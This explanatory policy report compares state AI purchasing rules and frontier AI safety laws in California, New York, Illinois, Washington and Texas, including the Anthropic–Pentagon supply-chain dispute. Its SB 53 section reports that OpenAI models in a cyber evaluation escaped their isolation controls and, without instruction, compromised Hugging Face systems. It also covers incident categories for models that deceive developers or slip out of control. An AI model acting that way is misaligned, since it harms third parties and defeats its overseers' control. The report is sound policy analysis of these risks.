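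Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Hegseth formally designated the company on March 3 under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, as the statutes required, and the courts disagreed.

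District Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, heard the case about the defense procurement statute. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that she first ruled for Anthropic on March 26. Newsom signed N-5-26 four days later. By the time of her final ruling on August 27, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and was relying mainly on its distrust of Anthropic. In that ruling, Judge Lin found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and misused the statute. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor, but found the much broader punishment unlawful.

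On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and upheld the designation by two votes to one. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The statute defines supply chain risk with verbs such as "sabotage", "manipulate" and "deny". Anthropic argued that these words imply hostile intent, which it did not have. The majority found no such requirement, so a company may be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could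 make it unreliable in military operations.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that under the majority's reading, a contractor is a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Her objection matters beyond this case because software companies routinely sell products with restrictions on use.

For now, one designation is unlawful and the other stands. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

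The dispute is also an extreme example of a government using its purchasing power against a frontier developer. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. That is far more than its $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, and much of the threat was that other customers might leave too. Anthropic still kept its two restrictions.

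### How California would respond to a federal designation

Under section 2, the state's chief information security officer must review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds a designation improper, DGS and CDT must issue guidance so that departments can keep buying from the company easily. The officer may also review other federal purchasing changes and recommend a response. Newsom's office said this would let the state separate its procurement approval from the federal government's if needed.

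The order's practical effect may be small, because the federal statutes at issue restrict federal purchasing and neither designation of Anthropic legally required a California department to stop buying Claude. A cautious department might still avoid a company that the Pentagon had called a security risk, and state guidance could reassure it. On a literal reading, the order also came too late to require a review of Anthropic's designation, which Hegseth had made almost four weeks earlier. The state could still have examined it under the optional power to review other federal changes.

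State guidance would help a reseller less. If the reseller in the benefits-line case had also held defense contracts when Hegseth announced his ban on doing business with Anthropic, it would have had good reason to stop selling Claude to everyone, including California. DGS guidance could not have released it from a federal restriction. Judge Lin's decision removed that particular ban, which probably did more for such a reseller than section 2 could.

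The order does not define "improper" either. Two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about designations from the same dispute, so the security officer would have little settled law to rely on. The officer could ask a narrower question, such as whether a product creates a security problem for California's own systems. The Pentagon's complaint that it could not use Claude for certain military tasks would have little relevance to that question.

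### When state and federal buyers want different things

The dispute over Claude was about how a customer may use a model. Federal buyers have also set terms on what a model may generate, and these could conflict with California's terms on bias.

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The White House Office of Management and Budget issued instructions for it that December in memorandum M-26-04. Federal agencies that buy large language models, the type of AI behind most chatbots, must require vendors to follow two "unbiased AI" principles. The first is truth-seeking, which covers factual accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. The order's main example of such an ideology is diversity,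 equity and inclusion. A vendor that breaches the terms and loses its contract may also have to pay for removing the model.

California and the federal government both want unbiased AI but mean different things by it. Suppose a developer finds that its model writes less favorable job references for women and adjusts the training to correct this. The developer could cite the correction in a California certification as evidence that it reduces harmful bias, but a federal official might ask whether it had built an ideological judgment into the model. The developer would have a good answer if it could show that the references had become more accurate, but a change to how the model discusses a contested political subject would be harder to defend.

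California's requirements are in tension with federal policy, but Cleary Gottlieb (2026) describes them as "not squarely contradictory to federal guidance". The firm warns that opponents may challenge them as "onerous" under a federal executive order. It advises companies to check that their work on bias would satisfy California "while minimizing the risk of federal scrutiny".

The potential conflict over surveillance is greater. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the federal government's standing contracts, circulated a draft clause that would extend a similar approach to civilian agencies. Under the draft, agencies could use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, and the system could not refuse a task because of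 the vendor's discretionary policies.

GSA considered adding the clause to its main schedule of contracts in one round of updates but deferred it after companies asked for more time, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. GSA's notice for the June 2026 round did not list the clause, although the agency had not specifically announced another delay. The Pentagon's rule therefore mattered more at that point than GSA's draft.

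On a strict reading, a company could satisfy both the Pentagon and California, because N-5-26 refers to protections against "unlawful" surveillance and the Pentagon asks only for lawful uses. A company with a policy against illegal surveillance could attest to it to California and still sign the Pentagon's contract. But if a company's safeguards go further than the law requires, as Anthropic's did, California might count the extra safeguards in its favor, while the Pentagon would insist on removing them.

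A vendor could try to avoid the problem by selling different versions. Anthropic already did this with Claude Gov, a set of models with their own usage policy for national security customers. This works well if each government's terms cover only the version it buys, but less well if a certification covers the whole company, because California could then ask about the safeguards on models the company sells to the Pentagon. Whether N-5-26 ever causes such a conflict depends on wording that DGS and CDT have not yet published.

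### Was the order a modest step or a major shift?

Ropes & Gray rightly calls the order "legally modest" but expects it to matter outside state government. The firm says large companies may adopt California's requirements in their own contracts, and smaller ones may use them to show that their products are trustworthy. It also suggests the order could become a national reference point for best practice. The Government Contractor (2026), a legal periodical on procurement, similarly expects "broad implications" for companies' AI policies nationally or globally.

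Cat Casey, a partner at Masters AI Legal, made the case for a major shift in an April commentary for Bloomberg Government. She argued that a procurement mechanism is faster than legislation and "harder to unwind than policy", and that AI vendors cannot afford to lose the California market. She predicted that the new standards would start to control access to that market on July 28.

July 28 was only the deadline for officials to send Newsom their recommendations, and vendors appear to have faced no new certification since. Her claim that the order would be hard to unwind is also doubtful, since Becerra will be able to withdraw it, and doing so will be easier if departments have not yet written any of its ideas into contracts. Ropes & Gray treated the same 120 days as a critical window for companies to engage with the state, although she maintained that companies could not lobby against a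 certification before it took effect.

Casey is more persuasive on section 2, which she considers the most consequential part of the order. It creates a procedure for California to keep buying from a company that has been excluded from federal procurement, as the Pentagon did to one company. A developer in a dispute with Washington therefore gets some political support and a customer that has promised to judge it separately. How much this helps the developer depends on how much California spends.

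She also argued that any government with a budget and an AI vendor could copy the method, and that there might soon be 50 state standards "pulling in different directions". Some states already had AI purchasing rules.

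## What do other states ask when they buy AI?

Texas, Washington and New York ask less of AI vendors than California does. Their rules also conflict less than Casey's prediction of 50 competing standards suggests. Washington requires some vendors to certify that they have an AI governance program, and Texas can void a contract if the vendor breaks the state's AI rules. New York's rules apply almost entirely to its own agencies. None of the three states requires vendors to report on catastrophic risk, although an optional questionnaire in Washington includes questions about some of the same risks.

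Many state documents on AI set rules only for agencies. In January 2024, for example, Maryland Governor Wes Moore created a subcabinet to plan guardrails for agencies' use of AI, according to PBS's *Washington state to develop guidelines for agencies using generative artificial intelligence*. Such rules can affect vendors indirectly, because an agency that has to assess a product's risks will probably ask the vendor about them. But the vendor doesn't have to answer unless the solicitation or contract requires it.

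### New York's rules for its own agencies

New York's main policy is *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), from the state's Office of Information Technology Services. It covers conventional AI and GenAI systems that could directly affect the public, including those an agency buys. Agency leaders must approve each new system. Staff must assess its risks and must themselves make any final decision that affects the public.

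Vendors and contractors must follow the policy when they use the state's computer systems, so it would apply to a consultant who runs an AI tool on those systems. But the policy does not require a company that sells an AI product to name the underlying model, describe its training data or share test results.

In April 2025, auditors for New York's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found too little central guidance and no inventory of the AI the state was using, according to the blog Public Personnel Law (2025). In a commentary the next month, reproduced on the blog as *New York State Needs Better Oversight* (2025), DiNapoli wrote that the state had since updated its policy and that a new law called for a public inventory.

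That inventory comes from an amendment to the LOADinG Act, a law on automated decision-making in government that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024. The original act required agencies to complete impact assessments of automated decision systems, which would have given them a reason to press vendors for technical information. The Legislature repealed this requirement in February 2025, restored it in a law signed in December 2025, and repealed it again in February 2026 through New York's *Senate Bill 8831* (2026). Neither version of the requirement took effect, according to *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a critical history of the law by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank.

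The act's job protections survived, and until July 2028 they bar New York's state agencies and nearly all its local public employers from using AI to displace employees or take over their existing duties. If the benefits department with the phone assistant were in New York, it might not be allowed to have the assistant take calls that its employees now answer, no matter how safe the product was. It could more easily defend using the assistant to help those employees find case files.

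The Manhattan Institute argues that the law stops AI from doing almost any task civil servants now perform. That reading may be too broad, because the protections apply only to systems that directly affect the public, and the institute found no formal disputes that would test how far they extend. Still, limiting what agencies can use AI for could reduce vendors' sales more than requiring a disclosure form would.

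### Washington's certification for high-risk systems

A January 2024 executive order in Washington State called for a rule requiring vendors of high-risk generative AI systems to certify that they have an AI governance program consistent with the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes this framework as voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI.

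WaTech, the state's technology agency, first included the certification in its *Initial procurement guidelines for public sector procurement, deployment, and monitoring* (2024), which were otherwise advisory. Its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) made the certification a firm instruction to agencies on December 11, 2025. The policy also requires contract terms on whether outside parties may train AI models on the state's more sensitive data.

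Washington's policy classifies a system as high-risk if it creates a high risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Its examples include biometric identification, health care, employment and law enforcement. The phone assistant might not qualify if it only told callers the status of their cases, but it probably would if it helped decide who receives benefits. California would rate it high-risk either way.

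Washington has already adopted a company-level attestation, which N-5-26 only asked California's officials to consider. The attestation is fairly weak because the policy does not require evidence, assign anyone to verify the certification or set a penalty for a false one. An agency could, however, write a remedy into its contract. The vendor certifies that "the vendor" has a governance program, so on a literal reading a reseller could certify its own program without saying anything about the developer's.

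Agencies can ask for more in their contracts. The Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Generative AI Contract Clauses* (2025) offers template terms that agencies may choose, change or leave out. It expects vendors to negotiate, especially over who owns the data. On discrimination and dangerous effects, for example, an agency can choose among three versions:

- The vendor ensures that the GenAI is non-discriminatory and reasonably well designed to avoid dangerous effects.
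- The vendor takes reasonable steps to ensure this.
- The vendor explains its risk management process if the agency asks.

The first version is very close to California's standard term, and WaTech listed California's guidelines and vendor form among the sources for its own 2024 guidelines.

California's terms leave it unclear whether a vendor must report a new version of a model it has already disclosed. One of Washington's clauses would fill that gap by requiring the vendor to report any modification of the system, including new training data, within a suggested 30 days and explain its effects in plain language. A frontier developer that updates its models often might not want to give resellers that information. Another Washington clause gives the agency reasonable access to training data and the algorithm at no cost. A frontier developer would probably resist that more strongly, and an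 agency that wanted the product could drop the clause.

### Texas's statute and its sanctions

Texas has the strongest sanctions of the three states, set by statute in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, which took effect on September 1, 2025. Its strictest rules cover "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are intended to make, or be a controlling factor in, a decision about someone's access to a government service. The phone assistant would not count if it only looked up cases, but one intended to decide eligibility for benefits would.

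For a heightened scrutiny system, the agency or the vendor must assess the system's limitations, its information governance practices and the risk of "unlawful harm". The statute defines unlawful harm as a decision that illegally harms a member of a protected class, which in practice means discrimination. The state's Department of Information Resources can ask for a copy of the assessment, but the public cannot.

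If a vendor breaks the rules, the state must go through several steps before it can exclude the company:

1. The attorney general, in consultation with the department, determines that the vendor violated the statute and sends it a written notice.
2. If the vendor does not respond or fix the violation within 30 days, the agency warns that it intends to void the contract.
3. The vendor has another 30 days to fix the violation. If it fails, the agency may void the contract and owes the vendor nothing further.
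4. If a vendor has more than one contract voided in this way, the department must refer it to the state comptroller, who may bar it from state contracts.

A company that wants to keep Texas as a customer therefore has ample opportunity to avoid debarment. The statute also places few duties directly on vendors. They must report violations they learn of and may have to complete the assessment, but most other requirements apply to agencies and local governments.

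The department's rules could make the statute more demanding. The Legislature told the department to set minimum standards consistent with the NIST framework, including guidelines on contracts that require vendors to have a risk management framework. This requirement resembles Washington's certification, but it would be a promise in the contract. The statute also created a sandbox in which vendors can test AI with public bodies without complying with every rule, if they submit a risk assessment and quarterly reports.

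A second Texas law from 2025, known as TRAIGA, regulates AI but is not a purchasing rule. According to the law firm Jackson Walker's summary, *Texas 89th Legislature*, its AI provisions apply to anyone who does business in Texas or develops or deploys AI there, and include disclosure requirements for government agencies that use AI.

| State rule | Legal form | What a vendor must disclose or promise | Who checks | Sanction for the vendor | Severe risk, developer's safety framework or model security |
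|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, S.B. 1964 | Statute | An assessment of a heightened scrutiny system, unless the agency does it | Department of Information Resources, attorney general | Voided contract, possible debarment | Nothing |
| Washington, 2025 AI policy | Binding on agencies | Certification of an AI governance program, for high-risk GenAI | No one named | None stated | Nothing specific |
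| Washington, 2025 contract clauses | Optional template | Model name, changes, test results, access to records | Buying agency | Termination if the risk is unacceptable | Only a general promise about dangerous effects |
| Washington, 2024 questionnaire | Optional sample | Answers to 21 questions | Buying agency | None stated | One question on testing for misuse |
| New York, 2024 AI policy | Binding on agencies | No disclosure about the product | Buying agency, technology office | None stated | Nothing |
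| New York, LOADinG Act | Statute | Nothing | Technology office keeps the inventory | None | Nothing |

### One question about dangerous capabilities

Question 15 of the sample questionnaire attached to WaTech's 2024 guidelines asks vendors whether anyone has tested the system for its potential to produce non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material or hateful content, for "offensive cyber capabilities", and for other types of misuse. It also asks for the results and a brief description of the tests.

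This question goes further than anything in California's vendor form. A model's ability to help with cyberattacks is one of the catastrophic risks SB 53 addresses, and "other types of misuse" is broad enough to include biological weapons. Frontier developers often publish such results when they release a model, so a reseller could answer fairly easily. But agencies do not have to ask the question, and the guidelines do not explain which results should worry them.

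A developer could cite its safety framework, which is its plan for managing severe risks from its models, as evidence of the governance program in Washington's certification. Washington does not require developers to have such a framework. None of the documents includes a question about how a developer protects its model weights. New York deals with frontier developers in separate legislation.

### Shared contracts

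States could have more influence if many asked for the same thing. NASPO ValuePoint is the obvious place to do this because it is the purchasing division of NASPO, an association of the chief procurement officials of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the territories. NASPO already trains officials on generative AI, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

In 2026 Utah, acting for the group, awarded new contracts for cloud services and software to 58 suppliers. Local governments and public universities can also use the contracts, which run from September 16, 2026, to September 15, 2036, with no renewals, according to NASPO ValuePoint's *Cloud and Software Solutions*. Before a state can take part, it must sign a participating addendum with the supplier that sets out who in the state may buy, according to NASPO ValuePoint's *Cloud & Software Solutions*. A state could also negotiate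 its own AI terms in the addendum.

The 58 suppliers that NASPO ValuePoint announced include large resellers such as Carahsoft, CDW and SHI, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Amazon. Carahsoft sells Claude to federal customers, according to its *OneGov Initiative*. A state might therefore be able to buy a frontier model through a NASPO contract that the developer never signed.

States can also buy frontier models through the federal government. In August 2025, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main schedule of contracts, which state and local governments can also use, FedScoop reported. In late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* page listed discounts for state and local governments of 40% on Claude usage and 50% on ChatGPT usage. Its special deals for Google's and xAI's products were only for federal agencies. OpenAI says that its agreement, which runs until the end of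 2028, has no minimum commitment and removes the usual $15 monthly fee per user.

These offers give states a reason not to negotiate their own terms. A small agency can get a large discount by accepting the terms GSA has already negotiated. If it asked for its own safety conditions, it would need more time and might lose the discount. GSA's priorities also differ from California's. When GSA added the three products to its schedule, its officials stressed that the arrangement fit the Trump administration's policy against "ideological bias" in AI.

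### Shared security reviews

GovRAMP, a nonprofit formerly called StateRAMP, lets governments share security reviews of cloud products. An independent assessor checks a product against a common set of security controls, and a state that accepts the result does not have to repeat the review. Some state and local governments require or accept GovRAMP authorization, and Texas runs a similar program of its own.

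At least one frontier developer has been through FedRAMP, the equivalent federal process. According to Carahsoft, Claude for Government is authorized at the "High" level. This suggests that frontier developers will accept demanding security reviews when they want government customers. But the reviews mainly protect the cloud service that handles government data. They may make model weights on that service harder to steal, but they don't necessarily cover copies elsewhere in the company or test what the model can do.

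### The GovAI Coalition's fact sheet and contract terms

The GovAI Coalition began after staff in San José, California, asked companies about privacy and data use in their AI products and the companies were hesitant to reply. Other governments had the same problem, and about 50 agencies attended a first meeting in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. By March 2024 the coalition had more than 150 local, county and state members, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported in an article co-written by a San José employee.

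That month the coalition published templates that any public body can use, including standard contract clauses and an AI FactSheet for vendors to fill in during procurement. The GovAI Coalition's current *FactSheet for AI Systems* has vendors describe the system's purpose, the field it is meant for and how they trained it. The coalition told vendors who completed an early version, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, that their answers would go into a shared registry and might become public. This approach could make it easier for outsiders to check a vendor's claims than it is in California and Texas, which keep comparable documents confidential.

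Interest in the templates extends beyond cities. The DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* includes standard provisions for AI systems and an "AI Factsheet for Third Party Systems", which has the same name as the coalition's early form. But the templates are voluntary, and the number of coalition members does not show how many agencies require them. It is unclear whether any frontier developer has completed a FactSheet or accepted the standard clauses.

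The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that states make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing contracts, alongside standard clauses based on the NIST framework. It argues that contract language can be easier to adopt politically than new AI laws. With a mandatory form, companies could no longer decline to answer and still hope to make the sale, as they could in San José, but their answers might not be useful. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of the coalition's FactSheet, notes that little evidence exists about how vendors and governments produce, interpret and use such documents.

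## What do state frontier AI laws require that purchasing rules do not?

State frontier AI laws require large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. State purchasing rules require none of this. The laws also apply to a different company than the purchasing rules do. When California's benefits department buys its phone assistant, the reseller signs the contract, but SB 53 applies directly to the developer that trained the underlying model.

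California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

### Which companies and dangers SB 53 covers

SB 53 covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with revenue above $500 million. The threshold counts computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use, so the publisher of the phone assistant would probably fall outside the law if it only fine-tuned a frontier model that another company had trained.

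The statute's definition of catastrophic risk depends on how the harm happens as well as on its scale. The model must contribute to the harm in one of these ways, according to the text in AGORA:

- by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
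- by evading the control of its developer or user

The condition about human oversight would probably exclude an attack on a hospital network in which criminals closely directed the model, however much damage the attack did. The statute also excludes information that is already public in a similar form, and lawful activity of the federal government. Military use of a model, such as the Pentagon's use of Claude, is therefore outside the definition as long as it is lawful.

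### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish on its website a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how the company manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews the risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. California's purchasing rules do not cover two of the other subjects, the security of unreleased model weights and the danger that a model used inside the company might get around the company's oversight.

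SB 53 leaves the substance of the framework to the developer. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, and developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could choose a very high threshold for dangerous capabilities and still comply. But a large developer that breaks its own published framework violates state law. It must also review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, including one that weakens its commitments, within 30 days, with a justification.

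The second public document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic version requires only simple facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

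Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Staff in the benefits department could read the developer's published framework and risk summaries without asking the reseller for anything, and they would know that the developer faces penalties for misleading statements. California's purchasing rules do not direct staff to consult these documents.

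### What developers must tell the state

Developers must produce a transparency report only when they make a model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company does not require one. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

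All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute recognizes four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
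- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior

Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES may accept a federal reporting scheme as a substitute if it is at least as strict as California's.

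By comparison, California's purchasing contracts require vendors to report GenAI that they had not previously disclosed. The benefits department would learn from such a report that the assistant had a new AI component, but not that the underlying model had deceived its developer.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

Because the state sees little of a developer's internal work, employees are an important source of information. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people within the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal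 reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. But an engineer outside the safety team who believes a model is dangerous has much weaker protection without evidence that the company broke a law.

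The penalties that the Attorney General can seek under SB 53 are modest. They apply only to large frontier developers, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they fail to. The statute also does not let any official block a release or withdraw a model. In this one respect, a state buyer has more power than the state's regulators, since a department can at least refuse to use a product it considers unsafe.

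### SB 53's first year

Little is publicly known about how developers have used the confidential channels since January 2026. The statute exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General must each produce annual reports starting January 1, 2027, but the reports can include only anonymized, aggregated information. Any penalty case would have to go to court, and it is unclear whether the Attorney General has begun one.

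An incident at OpenAI showed the limits of the law, which did not cover it. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company ran its models with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, no one had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

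This fell outside the law because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. A break-in that injures no one does not count as a loss of control, and the damage would have to exceed $1 billion to count as a catastrophe. Deception is the only category that requires no harm. For the case to qualify, an official would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, that this materially increased catastrophic risk, and that the evaluation was not designed to bring out such behavior. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, considers the omission a mistake.

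OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That removed some of the political resistance to a stricter law, although OpenAI could still oppose particular amendments.

The fullest study of SB 53's implementation so far is *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on November 10, 2026. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave the public exposed, so the law lets companies design their own safeguards and gives officials information to check them. The report treats several basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents.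 It concludes that California needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The report's contributors know the subject well but are not entirely detached from it, because some have since moved to Cal OES, Anthropic or OpenAI.

Others had identified the weakness in verification much earlier. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

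John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, is more favorable. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Hugging Face incident gives his argument some support, because the detailed definition of incidents that legislators wrote in 2025 proved too narrow within a year. The objection about verification remains, however, because a published framework is useful evidence only if someone can check whether the company follows it.

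### New York's RAISE Act

New York's frontier law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", but she had already agreed with the Legislature to amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They brought the act close to SB 53 and set its start date at January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

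The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. An event like the Hugging Face break-in could therefore fall outside New York's reporting duty as well. The required framework covers the same ten subjects, but developers must describe "in detail" how they handle them. The act has no section on whistleblowers and does not require an outside audit.

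New York sets a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has, while California allows 15 days. From January, a company that operates in both states will in practice have to investigate quickly enough to meet New York's deadline.

The act also creates a small regulatory office within the Department of Financial Services. Before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement with this office and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement must list the company's addresses and contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The company must renew the statement every two years and faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to file.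 The state learns from these statements which companies it is supervising, but a developer does not need the office's approval to release a model.

The office's power to write rules may matter more over time. It can consider additional reporting or publication requirements without waiting for the Legislature, whereas Cal OES has no comparably broad power under SB 53. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act's main duties and up to $3 million for each later one.

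### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires annual audits by independent third parties. Dougherty (2026) describes this requirement as the first in the nation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), whistleblower protections and a disclosure statement requirement similar to New York's apply from January 1, 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements apply from January 1, 2028.

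The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the one Pritzker signed, would require a large developer to hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The auditor would see the unredacted documents, although the developer could make it read them on site and restrict note-taking. The auditor would then report whether the developer had substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

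The audit addresses the complaint that no one checks whether companies follow their frameworks. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, including the duty to follow the company's own framework, and does not decide whether the framework is good enough, so a developer with weak commitments could pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor each year, which gives an auditor that hopes to be rehired some reason to be lenient, despite the ban on linking payment to results.

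| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Enacted, starts January 1, 2027 | Enacted, starts January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
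| Required outside audit | No | No | Annual |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together set a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models in these states as everywhere else. That seems right for published frameworks, since a company has little reason to write a different one for each state. The Illinois audit could have a similar effect, because officials and customers in states that require no audit could also read its published findings.

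### What California enacted in September 2026

California added two laws in September 2026 that concern those who check AI rather than the companies that build it. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry for AI auditors, who assess whether systems and models comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

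An auditor could find that a developer had published every document SB 53 requires, while a verification organization could still conclude that its model was dangerous. For now, California does not require frontier developers to hire either one to check their compliance with SB 53. The two laws prepare a supply of qualified checkers, which the state would need before it could sensibly require checks.

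In Executive Order N-9-26, the Governor of California moved the SB 813 deadline up to May 1, 2027, and told GovOps to complete its first tasks under AB 1405 by December 1, 2027.

The order also gave GovOps until November 16, 2026 to report on whether four changes to the law would be feasible and effective:

- placing verification organizations inside large developers' labs to carry out periodic audits and evaluations
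- requiring independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include the kind of loss of control that developers had recently reported

The last item would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. Newsom referred in the order's preamble to AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and to individuals' apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products.

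### What California has only proposed

On November 18, 2026, GovOps published recommendations that would change the basic design of SB 53, though none is law. Under SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework. According to the Governor of California's summary of the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow and would require independent safety testing and verification at every stage, from training through deployment. This goes beyond the Illinois audit because an outside body would test safety as well as compliance, and would do so before release.

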